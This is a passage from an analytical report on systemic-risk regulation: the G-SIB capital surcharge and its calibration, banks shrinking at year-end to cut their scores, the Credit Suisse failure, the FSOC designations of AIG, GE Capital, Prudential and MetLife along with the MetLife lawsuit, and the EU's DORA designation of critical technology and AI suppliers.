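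Method 2 also replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding, money borrowed for short periods from other institutions rather than from ordinary depositors. These lenders can withdraw their money within days and force the bank to sell assets at low prices, as in the bond example, where such a sale hurt nine other banks. The rule weights the funding by type and remaining maturity, divides it by risk-weighted assets, and multiplies the result by 350. If the invented bank has $1,500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $540 billion of weighted short-term funding, this part of its score is 540 / 1,500 × 350 = 126. If the other four categories add 514, the total is 640, which falls in the 630 to 729 band and brings a surcharge of 3.5%.

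The higher of the two surcharges applies, so the bank must hold an extra 3.5% of $1,500 billion, or $52.5 billion. Method 1 alone would have required $22.5 billion. The bank must fund that much more of its business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before creditors suffer any, but it does not pay the surcharge to anyone. If its capital drops into this buffer, it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses.

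### Why five times the damage means 3.5% more capital

In a white paper called *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015), the Federal Reserve explained how it arrived at surcharges of this size. It started from the idea of expected impact, meaning the probability that a bank fails multiplied by the damage its failure would do. A G-SIB should have no greater expected impact than a reference bank, a large bank that falls just outside the regime:

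P(G-SIB fails) × damage from the G-SIB = P(reference bank fails) × damage from the reference bank

So if a G-SIB's failure would do five times as much damage, it should be one fifth as likely to fail. To work out how much capital that takes, the Federal Reserve looked at the returns of the 50 largest American banks going back to the 1980s and fitted a curve to the worst quarters. On this curve, large losses become exponentially rarer as they get larger. Each extra point of capital (1% of risk-weighted assets) cuts the probability of failure by about 37%, whatever the starting point. The surcharge that balances the equation is then:

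surcharge in % = 2.18 × ln(damage from the G-SIB / damage from the reference bank)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Twice the damage calls for 1.5% more capital, five times for 3.5%, and ten times for 5%.

Nobody can observe the damage in advance, so the score stands in for it, on the assumption that a bank with twice the score would do twice the damage. With a reference bank that scores 128, just under the cutoff, a G-SIB that scores 640 would do five times the damage and need a 3.5% surcharge, which matches the rule. At other scores the match is looser, because the surcharge rises in equal steps under the rule but follows a curve under the formula. Choosing a reference bank whose failure would do half as much damage raises every surcharge by 1.5 points. Data can't determine the right reference bank, because choosing one means deciding how much expected damage the public should accept.

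This calculation doesn't include the other G-SIBs. Two banks with the same score get the same surcharge, even if the first holds the same assets as the other banks and would fail with them, while the second would survive. The Shapley value would give the first bank a larger share of the risk. The formula also treats each failure as a separate event, so it leaves out the extra damage when several large banks fail at once. Method 1 does use shares, but a bank's share of the world's payments or derivatives doesn't measure how much it contributes to a crisis.

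The surcharge is based on the damage that one bank's failure would do. American regulators could therefore place a $52.5 billion obligation on a named company without estimating its share of a joint risk. But they needed a rough estimate of how much harm it could do compared with other companies, and a curve relating its capital to the probability of that harm. The curve came from three decades of recorded bank losses.

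### Lending and risk after the surcharge

A bank can meet a surcharge by adding equity or by cutting risky assets, and a common objection is that it will cut loans. *GSIB Surcharges and Bank Lending* (Favara, Ivanov and Rezende, 2021) tested this with supervisory data on large corporate loans in the United States. It compared loans to the same firm from different banks, because G-SIBs might have customers who happened to want less credit. A firm that needs less credit should borrow less from all its banks, so a fall only at the banks with higher surcharges suggests that those banks were less willing to lend. G-SIBs did cut their commitments by a few percent relative to other banks, but the firms borrowed more elsewhere and their total borrowing did not noticeably fall.

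In *The Impact of G-SIB Identification on Bank Lending*, Behn and Schramm (2021) used data on syndicated loans, which several banks make together, to compare G-SIBs with other banks before and after the reforms. They found no effect on the overall supply of credit, but G-SIBs moved towards safer borrowers and loans. In *The Impact of the Designation of Global Systemically Important Banks on Their Business Model*, Violon, Durant and Toader (2020) followed 97 large banks from 2005 to 2016. After designation, G-SIBs' balance sheets grew more slowly, which lowered their leverage, and their return on equity fell.

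These results are mildly encouraging, because the banks became somewhat safer and their customers seem to have found credit. But the same banks also faced new rules on liquidity, leverage, stress tests and loss-absorbing debt at around the same time, so comparing G-SIBs with other banks before and after the reforms mostly measures the combined effect of all the rules. The American loan study can better isolate the effect of the surcharge because it can use differences in the surcharge between banks. But it covers years when other lenders were healthy, and in a crisis a firm that loses a credit line at one bank could find it much harder to replace. When lending moves to institutions without a surcharge, some of the risk moves too.

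### Smaller on 31 December

Under the 2015 rule, banks report most of the indicators as they stand on 31 December. The invented bank has 640 points, 11 above the next band down. If it cuts its score to 629 on that day alone, a reduction of less than 2%, its surcharge falls from 3.5% to 3%, which frees $7.5 billion of capital.

Derivatives offer one way to do this. The rule counts their notional amount, the sum on which the parties calculate payments, which is usually far larger than anything they could lose. Suppose a bank pays one party a fixed interest rate on $1 billion and receives almost the same rate on $1 billion from another. If it can cancel both contracts, its notional amount falls by $2 billion but its exposure to interest rates barely changes. Each trillion dollars of privately traded derivatives adds about 1.55 points under method 2, so 11 points corresponds to about $7 trillion.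 The largest dealers have tens of trillions outstanding.

In a Federal Reserve research note, *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020) found that American G-SIBs lowered their surcharges by reducing the notional amount of their derivatives in the fourth quarter relative to other quarters. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern across a range of activities in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*. The year-end reductions were larger at banks with more to gain from a lower score and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust.

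That second finding helps to rule out a seasonal slowdown as the explanation. Business slows down in late December for everyone, but there is no obvious reason it should slow down more at banks with a stronger incentive to shrink. Permanently cancelling redundant contracts is arguably what regulators wanted, since a bank with fewer contracts is easier to wind up. But if a bank shrinks for only a few days, it lowers its measured importance and is just as dangerous for the rest of the year. Shrinking may also do some harm, because clients who rely on the bank for short-term loans have to borrow elsewhere on the same day as everybody else.

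### The proposal of March 2026

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed several changes to the rule, two of which would make these year-end adjustments less rewarding. Banks would report annual averages of daily or monthly values for certain indicators. If the invented bank cut 11 points from its score for one day, a daily average would fall by only 0.03 points. The bands under method 2 would also be narrower, so crossing a boundary would change the surcharge less. With bands of 20 points worth 0.1% each, for example, an 11-point cut could save at most $1.5 billion instead of $7.5 billion.

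The change that affects capital most directly is a cut in the fixed coefficients used in method 2. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the combined method 2 scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18%, while their method 1 scores fell by 3%. Method 2 uses dollar amounts, so its scores rose as American banks' balance sheets grew after the pandemic began. Method 1 divides by a global total, which was also growing. The Federal Reserve concluded that part of the rise in method 2 scores reflected inflation and economic growth rather than greater systemic risk. It proposed dividing the coefficients by 1.2 to match the gap of about 20 percentage points between the changes in the two scores.

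For the invented bank, the 514 points from the four categories would fall to about 428. The proposal also changes how banks count short-term funding, which is meant to make up about 20% of G-SIBs' scores overall. If it made up 20% of this bank's score, the total would be 535. Under the existing bands, the surcharge would drop from 3.5% to 3% and the bank would need $7.5 billion less capital, even though its business had not changed.

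After that, the coefficients would shrink each year in line with nominal growth in the American economy, which includes inflation, averaged over three years. (They would not increase if that average turned negative, because higher surcharges could worsen a long recession.) The Federal Reserve also asked for comments on an alternative that adjusts only for consumer prices. Suppose a bank has 640 points and its activities all grow by 5% a year, in line with the economy, while prices rise by 3%. If method 2 counted all its activities in dollars, then after ten years its score would be about 1,040 with fixed coefficients, 776 with the price adjustment and 640 with the proposed one. Its surcharge on the existing bands would be 5.5%, 4% and 3.5% respectively.

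Some adjustment seems reasonable. A $3 trillion bank is a bigger danger to a $15 trillion economy than to a $30 trillion one, and inflation alone shouldn't push banks into higher bands. But the comparison with method 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. Method 1 scores stay flat whenever American G-SIBs grow as fast as the rest of the global group, so every bank in the group could double its derivatives and its lending to the others, raising the joint risk, without changing the scores. Growth in the economy is a better yardstick than growth in other banks. The proposal would use economic growth from now on, but it based the one-time cut on the growth of other banks.

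The banks disagreed about how to count short-term funding. Under the current formula, a bank with $200 billion of weighted funding and $700 billion of risk-weighted assets gets 100 points, while one with $400 billion of funding and $1,600 billion of risk-weighted assets gets 87.5. The second bank scores lower even though it has twice as much of this fragile funding. If it added $400 billion of risky loans without any new short-term funding, its score would drop to 70. The proposal would count the dollar amount of funding instead of its ratio to risk-weighted assets, which would give the second bank twice the points of the first. According to Volkova (2026), in *Clash of titans*, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America objected to this change, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. These positions are roughly what one would expect from the arithmetic, since the first two have very large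 loan books and the other two have smaller balance sheets that rely more on markets.

The Financial Services Forum, whose members are the eight American G-SIBs subject to the surcharge, also submitted a joint comment with the Bank Policy Institute. Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, supported some parts of the proposal and opposed others. It listed eight legal and procedural deficiencies and argued that the Federal Reserve had to address them in a separate notice before issuing any final rule.

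By late 2026 American surcharges had moved unusually far from the international standard. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reported that six American banks faced higher surcharges at home than under the Basel method, and that the proposed reforms could narrow the gap. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the new framework to be final shortly but gave no date. Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, reported on 6 December that the Board had since scheduled a vote for 10 December. The 2015 formula remains in force until the Board adopts a final rule.

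### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse had been on the list of G-SIBs since the first one in 2011. The November 2022 list put it in the lowest band, with a surcharge of 1%. At the end of that year its equity was 14.1% of risk-weighted assets, well above the minimum. It also met the international liquidity standard, but less than three months later it could not survive on its own.

Credit Suisse had had years of scandals and losses, including a loss of about $5 billion on a single client, the investment firm Archegos, in 2021. Rumours about the bank's health spread in October 2022, and customers withdrew about 110 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of the year. Withdrawals accelerated again in March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States. On 19 March the Swiss authorities announced that its competitor UBS would buy it for 3 billion francs.

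To make the merger possible, the government used emergency law to bypass a shareholder vote and guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets once UBS had borne the first 5 billion. The Swiss National Bank's emergency lending to the bank peaked at 168 billion francs, partly backed by a government guarantee. The supervisor, FINMA, wrote off about 16 billion francs of bonds that were meant to absorb losses in an emergency. That August, UBS gave up the loss guarantee. Taxpayers lost nothing on it, but they had carried a risk that the reforms after 2008 were supposed to remove.

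One failure doesn't refute a rule meant to make failures rarer. On the Federal Reserve's curve, a surcharge of 1% cuts the probability of failure by 37%, which leaves most of the risk in place. Credit Suisse is stronger evidence against the way the curve represents failure. In the expected-impact calculation, a bank fails when its losses use up its capital, but Credit Suisse still had tens of billions of francs of equity on its books when its customers stopped trusting it. An extra point or two of capital might have reassured some of them, but they left because they doubted the bank had a future, and its capital ratio was already higher than that of many banks whose depositors stayed.

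G-SIBs also have to prepare for their own failure by issuing debt that authorities can convert into equity and by planning for an orderly wind-down. The Financial Stability Board, in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), concluded that this preparation had given the Swiss authorities a workable alternative for Credit Suisse. They could have written down its debt and recapitalised it, but they preferred to sell it to UBS. The Board upheld the international framework and recommended work on several weak points, including public liquidity support for a bank in resolution and the legal obstacles to converting bonds held by investors abroad. This verdict is fairly generous, given that the plan was never used and that a government with one weekend to act may always prefer a buyer to an untested procedure.

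*Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), FINMA's review, described the regulator's supervision as active but not effective enough. FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that required action, 113 of them high or critical risks. It asked for stronger powers, including the power to fine banks and a regime that makes named senior managers responsible for particular decisions. In December 2024, a parliamentary commission of inquiry mainly blamed years of mismanagement by the bank's directors and executives. But it also criticised FINMA for a 2017 concession that softened the effect of a stricter method of valuing the parent bank's subsidiaries, which made the parent bank look better capitalised.

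The takeover removed one G-SIB and enlarged another, UBS, which moved up a band on the November 2023 list, from a surcharge of 1% to 1.5%. In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed requiring UBS's parent bank to back its foreign subsidiaries fully with capital, so that a fall in their value could not weaken the parent as it had at Credit Suisse.

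## Four companies designated systemically important: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife

The G-SIB surcharge applies only to banks, but some of the worst trouble in 2008 came from other companies, such as the insurer AIG. In 2010 Congress gave a panel of American regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), the power to designate a financial company that isn't a bank as systemically important, which puts it under Federal Reserve supervision and brings extra duties. The council decides case by case rather than by formula. It has to argue that the particular company could endanger the financial system, and the company can dispute the argument in court. The council has designated four companies in this way, and all four have since lost the designation.

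### How the council designates a company

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the crisis, lets the council designate a company under either of two tests. The first is whether "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability. The second is whether the company's activities could do so because of their nature, size, concentration or links to other firms, even while the company is healthy. The council relied on distress all four times, so nobody knows how a court would treat a designation based on activities alone. That leaves a gap for anyone who wants to copy the system for AI developers, because bankruptcy isn't the main danger they pose.

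The power covers only companies that get at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities or have at least 85% of their assets related to them. The law lists ten factors for the council to consider but assigns them no weights. They include the company's leverage, its reliance on short-term funding, its importance as a lender and how closely other regulators already supervise it.

District judge Rosemary Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, describes the three-stage review that the council adopted in 2012. The council first screened a broad group of companies using numerical thresholds. It then studied the companies it had selected, relying mainly on public data and other regulators' files. A company learned it was under review only at the third stage, when it could submit evidence and ask for a hearing. MetLife's representatives met the council's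 staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages.

Designation requires a two-thirds vote of the council, including the Treasury Secretary's vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council*. That means seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled. The Federal Reserve must then set standards for the company's capital, leverage, liquidity and risk management, and require a plan for winding it up. The council reviews each designation at least once a year and can remove it by the same majority. A company that sues has to show that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard under which judges usually defer to the agency.

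### Three insurers and a lender

| Company | Designated | Vote | Company's response | End of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 8 July 2013 | Unanimous | Accepted it | Council vote, September 2017 |
| GE Capital | 8 July 2013 | 9–0, one recusal | Sold most of its business | Council vote, June 2016 |
| Prudential | 19 September 2013 | 7–2 | Asked for a hearing, did not sue | Council vote, October 2018 |
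| MetLife | 18 December 2014 | 9–1 | Sued | Court ruling, March 2016 |

AIG was the easiest case to make, since the government had rescued it in 2008 with commitments that eventually reached about $182 billion. FSOC's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding American International Group, Inc* (2013) notes that AIG did not ask for a hearing. The council's main fear about all three insurers was a kind of run, in which customers would rush to cash in life insurance and annuities and the insurer would have to sell bonds quickly to pay them. Those sales would push down prices and hurt other holders of the same bonds, while banks and investors with claims on the insurer would take losses directly.

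AIG still did not contest its designation when the council reviewed it in 2015. That autumn the investor Carl Icahn urged the company to split into three, partly to escape designation, but AIG kept its main businesses together. It had already sold or wound down a lot of its business since its rescue. The council voted six to three to remove the designation in 2017, finding that AIG's debts and derivatives exposed other firms less than before.

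Prudential's designation drew two dissents, from Roy Woodall, the council's independent member with insurance expertise, and Edward DeMarco, the acting head of the federal housing finance regulator. Woodall objected that the council feared a run in which customers across the whole business cashed in at once, which had never happened at a large life insurer, and that it gave too little credit to the state regulators who can halt withdrawals. When the council released Prudential in 2018, the company had more assets than when it was designated, and it had changed less than the council's assessment of the danger it posed.

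Woodall also cast the only vote against designating MetLife. The majority concluded that MetLife's distress could cause significant losses at firms with claims on it and force it into rapid asset sales. The majority also found that existing regulators could not prevent this and that the company's complexity would make it hard to wind up.

### How GE Capital shrank its way out

GE Capital, the finance arm of the industrial group General Electric, lent to more than 243,000 commercial customers and 57 million American consumers. It funded much of this lending with short-term borrowing. FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) explains why FSOC had designated the company. At the end of 2012, GE Capital was the country's largest issuer of commercial paper, which is short-term debt that companies sell to investors, with $43 billion outstanding.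 Money market funds held a lot of this paper, so GE Capital's failure could have left several funds unable to repay investors in full, as Lehman's failure did to one fund in 2008. GE Capital also held assets much like those of the biggest banks, so a hurried sale would have pushed down the value of the banks' assets too.

In April 2015, 21 months after the designation, General Electric announced that it would sell most of GE Capital. According to GE (2015), the plan covered about $200 billion of "ending net investment", its measure of the money tied up in the business. GE would shed another $75 billion by separating its consumer lender, Synchrony, and through other deals it had already announced. It would keep about $90 billion. GE (2016) reported that a year later it had signed deals worth about $165 billion and completed $145 billion of them.

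The council calculated that GE Capital had disposed of about $272 billion of assets since 2012. Its short-term funding had fallen from $98 billion to $14 billion, and money market funds no longer held any of its commercial paper. The parent company had also guaranteed nearly all of GE Capital's remaining debt. In June 2016 the council removed the designation without a dissenting vote.

It is hard to say how much of this the designation caused, but regulators could reasonably take some credit. The April announcement listed ending the designation among its headline points. In an August 2015 announcement, General Electric described a sale of deposits as a "key step" towards becoming less systemically important. Its chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt, said that losing the label was one of the goals, according to FedFin's *With GE Capital Wind-Down, Regulators Notch a Big Win*.

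But GE Capital had been shrinking since 2008, five years before its designation. Its ending net investment fell from $538 billion that year to $363 billion at the end of 2014, or about $29 billion a year. The council's account lists four reasons the company gave for leaving these businesses, none of them designation: a worse outlook for large lenders funded by the markets, evidence that other owners would value the assets more, good prices, and a closer fit with the industrial business. Regulators were partly responsible for the worse outlook, though, so that reason isn't fully separate from designation.

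The Federal Reserve issued its order applying the enhanced standards in July 2015, three months after General Electric announced its exit (Federal Reserve's *Application of Enhanced Prudential Standards and Reporting Requirements* (2015)). The company was therefore responding to rules it expected. The Federal Reserve already supervised the company because it owned a savings bank, so designation changed less for GE Capital than for an insurer.

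Designation most likely made General Electric sell more, and sell faster, than it otherwise would have. A bank that trims its G-SIB score can drop one band and hold somewhat less capital. A designated company that shrinks by a third may keep the label and all its costs, so it has a reason either to shrink much further or not to shrink at all. AIG and Prudential had the same label but did not break themselves up to escape it. General Electric could sell its lending business more easily because it mainly made jet engines and turbines.

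Some of the risk moved to other companies. Wells Fargo bought some of the property loans and Goldman Sachs took over about $16 billion of deposits, and both are G-SIBs. The fall in short-term funding is better evidence that the system became safer, because lenders could have withdrawn that funding in a panic.

### MetLife v. FSOC

MetLife sued in January 2015, and Collyer ruled in its favour in March 2016. She rejected the company's claim that its large foreign business made it ineligible, but found three faults serious enough to cancel the designation.

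The council designated MetLife without assessing how likely the company was to fall into distress. In its 2012 guidance, the council had sorted its evidence into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability were for judging how far a company's distress would spread, while leverage, reliance on funding that could run out, and existing supervision were for judging how vulnerable the company was to distress. For MetLife, the council used all six to judge the effects of distress. Hughes Hubbard's *Risk Is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports that Collyer called this approach "undeniably inconsistent" with the guidance.

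The government replied that the law requires the council to assume a company is in distress and consider what would follow. That is a natural reading of the text, and Collyer didn't rule it out. An agency may change its interpretation if it says so and explains why, but the council insisted that it had changed nothing. It might have fixed this fault by acknowledging the change and briefly explaining it.

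There is also a practical reason to leave out a company's likelihood of failure. SRISK showed AIG as adequately capitalised until July 2007, 14 months before its rescue. A council that had considered likelihood at the time might well have decided not to designate it. The Basel Committee's score leaves out likelihood too, but it only sets the size of a surcharge, whereas designation is all or nothing. If the council ignored likelihood entirely, it could designate any sufficiently large company, however safe.

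Under the guidance, a company could be designated only if its failure would "materially impair" the firms exposed to it and significantly damage the economy. The council added up other firms' exposure to MetLife but did not estimate how much they would lose or which of them would be in trouble. Collyer found that the council had never established a basis for saying those firms would be materially impaired, according to *Court Rules FSOC Failed to Show MetLife Is a Threat*.

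Suppose 20 banks each have $1 billion at stake in an insurer. If collateral covers 60% of each claim and the banks eventually recover half of the rest, each bank loses $200 million. If each has $50 billion of equity, that loss is 0.4% of it. None of the banks would be in danger, even though their combined exposure is $20 billion.

In the government's defence, the legal test is only whether a company's distress "could" pose a threat. That requires a prediction, and a panic is very hard to model. In 2008 much of the damage came from lenders who had no direct claim on a failed firm but feared that their own borrowers would be next. An estimate of direct losses would miss that. But if the worry is panic, the council needs to explain why this company's failure would start one, and a total of exposures doesn't explain that.

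**Cost to the company.** In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency acted unreasonably in deciding to regulate power plants without considering cost. The law in that case required the agency to act where "appropriate and necessary". Dodd-Frank requires the council to consider its ten factors and any other "risk-related factors" that it deems appropriate. The government argued that a company's compliance costs are irrelevant to whether its distress would threaten the system, according to Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*. Collyer answered that the council couldn't know whether a designation does more harm than good if it ignored costs. She wrote that the council had "intentionally refused to consider the cost of regulation" (Courthouse News).

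Collyer's answer is sensible policy, but it was probably the part of the ruling most vulnerable on appeal, because the words "risk-related" seem to narrow what the council must weigh. It would also have been difficult to carry out, since the Federal Reserve hadn't yet written standards for designated insurers and the council would have had to estimate the cost of rules that did not exist.

The government appealed, and 20 current and former Democratic members of Congress filed a supporting brief, as American Banker's *GE Capital No Longer a Systemic Threat* reported. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew argued that the ruling imposed requirements Congress had never enacted. The appeals court heard the case in October 2016 but still had not ruled when the Trump administration took office and ordered a review of the designation process. The council dropped the appeal in January 2018. As a result, no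 higher court has ruled on any of the three points, and another district judge is free to disagree with Collyer.

Collyer asked for much less certainty than the 90% that Danielsson and colleagues assumed a regulator would need. She wanted the council to apply its own published standard or explain the change, estimate the harm, and consider the cost. None of this required measuring MetLife's share of systemic risk, and a careful regulator could have done most of it with the evidence in MetLife's 21,000 pages. But the council would have had to quantify the harm it feared, and MetLife might have been able to show that the estimated harm was too small to justify designation.

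Some designations have caused much less trouble. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight payment, clearing and settlement systems have been on a separate list of systemically important utilities since 2012. They mostly answer to the regulators they already had, and their customers often have no alternative provider. Both facts probably make designation less burdensome and harder to dispute.

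### What the label cost, and what it changed

MetLife's shares rose by about 5% on the day of the ruling, adding more than $2 billion to its value. The rise is a rough measure of what investors thought the label would cost them, but it is probably an underestimate, because the share price already reflected some chance of a win. If investors had put that chance at 40%, the rise would show only the remaining 60% of the gain, and the full cost would be about 8% of the company's value. The expected appeal would push the figure higher still.

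The rise in MetLife's shares is also evidence against a common objection to designation, that investors will treat the label as a promise of rescue and lend to the company at lower rates. If shareholders had valued such a promise more than they disliked the coming rules, the shares should have fallen. General Electric's shares rose by about 11% when it announced its exit, but the same announcement included a share buyback of up to $50 billion, so the increase is weak evidence about the label's effect.

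MetLife also reduced its size. In January 2016, while its case was still undecided, it announced that it would separate much of its American retail life insurance and annuity business, citing the burden that expected capital rules would place on a designated company. Designation may have prompted the plan, but MetLife evidently had other reasons to carry it out, since it completed the separation in 2017, more than a year after winning in court.

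So the designation influenced what two of the four companies decided to own. These cases can't show whether the duties that came with it would have made a company safer, because the Federal Reserve never finalised capital standards for the designated insurers, and GE Capital was already selling its business by the time its own order arrived.

### Activities or companies: the rules of 2019, 2023 and 2026

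Since the MetLife case, each change of administration has brought new guidance on when the council may designate a company. The law itself has stayed the same. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) compare the versions, which differ mainly as follows:

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Individual companies | Activities across the market | Either | Activities across the market |
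| Cost-benefit test | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Likelihood of distress | On paper, but not applied to MetLife | Yes | No | Yes |
| Damage that counts as a threat | "Significant" damage to the economy | "Severe" damage | Substantially impairing the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe" damage |

Under an activities-based approach, the council first looks for risky products or practices and asks the responsible regulators to act. It considers designating a company only if that fails. The 2026 proposal would also give a company under review a chance to avoid designation. The council would tell it what to fix and expect it to address the danger within 180 days. GE Capital, by contrast, had to make its changes while it was designated.

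The result of the cost-benefit test depends on the likelihood of distress. Suppose an insurer's collapse would cost the economy $200 billion, and supervision by the Federal Reserve would halve the chance of it. If that chance is 0.5% a year, designation is worth $500 million a year. At 0.1%, it is worth $100 million. If the rules cost the company and its customers $300 million a year, the council should designate the company only in the first case. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.5% chance from a 0.1% chance for a company that has never failed, so the outcome would depend heavily on who makes the estimate. The proposal does allow the council to use ranges and to count benefits it can't quantify.

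The council approved the proposal unanimously on 25 March 2026, and FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2026) record the members' reasons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the early designations had exposed the shortcomings of relying on action against single firms. Travis Hill, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, argued that it is extremely difficult to project the effects of distress at such varied companies, and that designation inevitably means picking winners and losers. Jonathan Gould, who oversees national banks and had been on the team that advised MetLife during its designation, called the government's treatment of the company one of the worst abuses of power he had seen. Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, thought the proposal could not go far enough, because only Congress can correct what he regards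 as a flawed power.

Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, also backed the proposal and said that a very high bar for designation was appropriate. He had been on the council in November 2023 when it voted, again unanimously, for the guidance that lowered the bar (U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2023)). The council had made no new designations in between that could have shown whether the bar was too high or too low, so the reversals seem to have resulted more from elections than from evidence.

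Americans for Financial Reform, Public Citizen and the Sierra Club opposed the change, arguing in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* that it will make firms that endanger financial stability harder to designate. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC’s Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations Undermines its Ability* (2026) says that large insurers, mortgage lenders that aren't banks, and private equity and credit firms could escape designation.

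The case for regulating activities first is strong where many firms do the same dangerous thing, because a rule for all of them treats competitors alike and leaves no undesignated rival to take over the business. For example, one danger was that GE Capital's failure would set off withdrawals from money market funds. In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission changed the rules for those funds. This dealt with part of the danger from every company that borrowed from them, and the commission didn't have to prove anything about GE Capital.

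But an activities-based approach can miss dangers that come from combining several activities in one company. GE Capital was the largest issuer of commercial paper but had only 3.3% of the market, a share that would hardly stand out in a review of that market. The council was worried because GE Capital depended on this paper while also lending to millions of customers and owning the same kinds of assets as the big banks. The council also has little power to regulate activities itself. Its formal recommendations to other regulators are not binding, and where a market has no main financial regulator, it can only suggest legislation to Congress. *FSOC Once Again Proposes a Higher Bar*, by the law firm Debevoise (2026), reports that the council concedes the approach may be less precise when several regulators have to coordinate.

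The proposed process would also be slow. The council took seventeen months from telling MetLife it was under review to holding the final vote. Under the proposal, the council would begin that kind of detailed study only after it had tried working through other regulators and then waited, generally up to 180 days, for the problem to be fixed. This could work for a danger that builds up over years, but short-term lenders can withdraw their money within days.

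The proposal was still not final in July, when the council heard a summary of the public comments and said it would keep working on the guidance (U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026)). The account of its next meeting, on 29 September, mentions votes only on the budget and the previous minutes (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026)). So the 2023 guidance, which took effect in January 2024, appears to remain in force. It requires neither a cost-benefit test nor an estimate of how likely distress is, and the council has not used it to designate any company.

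## Technology suppliers designated by financial regulators in Europe and Britain

The American council has not designated a company since MetLife in 2014. European and British regulators designated 23 companies as suppliers to financial firms between November 2025 and November 2026. These companies provide cloud computing, software, market data and similar services, and a long outage at one of them could stop hundreds of banks and insurers from working at once.

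### How the EU identifies a critical supplier

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs how EU financial firms manage technology risks, report incidents and deal with suppliers. It also lets the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate a supplier as critical. Every firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, so the authorities can count how many firms depend on each supplier.

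The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets numerical tests that a supplier has to pass before the authorities look at it closely. They count only services that support a firm's critical or important functions. Here are the tests applied to two invented suppliers, one selling record-keeping software and the other an AI model:

| Test | Pass mark | Software | AI model |
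|---|---|---|---|
| Share of EU insurers that use it | 10% | 12% | 60% |
| Those users' share of all insurers' assets | 10% | 15% | 70% |
| Systemically important banks served | One G-SIB, or three others (one is enough if its score is very high) | Three others | One G-SIB |
| Other systemic firms served | One exchange, clearing house or similar, or three of other kinds | Three insurers | One exchange |
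| Insurers with no adequate alternative | 10% in this row or the next | 4% | 1% |
| Insurers that would find it very hard to switch | 10% in this row or the last | 11% | 3% |
| Result | | Passes | Fails |

A supplier can meet the 10% tests in any category of financial firm, not just insurers. The AI model has five times as many users, but it fails the tests because nearly all of them could switch to another model. If a supplier meets the tests, the authorities judge how badly an interruption would hurt its customers and how much those customers depend on one another. The supplier can respond before the authorities decide.

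The authorities compare each of these percentages only with the 10% line. The percentages aren't shares of a joint risk, so it doesn't matter if they add up to 180% because three suppliers each serve 60% of insurers. An error in one supplier's figure doesn't affect the others, whereas Citigroup's share of total SRISK depended on the estimates for six other banks.

The tests can still miss a risk that many small suppliers share. Twelve suppliers that each serve 8% of insurers would fall below the threshold, even if all twelve had built their products on the same flawed model. The regulation partly addresses this by having the authorities assess subcontractors too, so the model's developer could itself be designated. That could matter a lot for AI, since many banks get a model through another company's software.

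The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) has 19 names, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, SAP, Deutsche Telekom and Bloomberg, but no company that mainly develops AI models. The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) that some missing suppliers arguably meet the criteria, and pointed to recent outages, including one on the day the list was published.

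Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. There is no timetable, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list of designated suppliers.

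### What an EU overseer can demand

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated supplier. The overseer can request information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If a supplier doesn't cooperate, the overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months (Springlex, 2022). A company with yearly revenue of €36.5 billion earns an average of €100 million a day, so it would pay up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months, which is half a percent of its yearly revenue.

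This penalty enforces requests for information, inspections and follow-up reports, but not the recommendations themselves. A supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it won't. If it refuses, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of the service. That threat is weak because the authorities designated the supplier partly because its customers would struggle to replace it.

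### Britain's nine critical third parties

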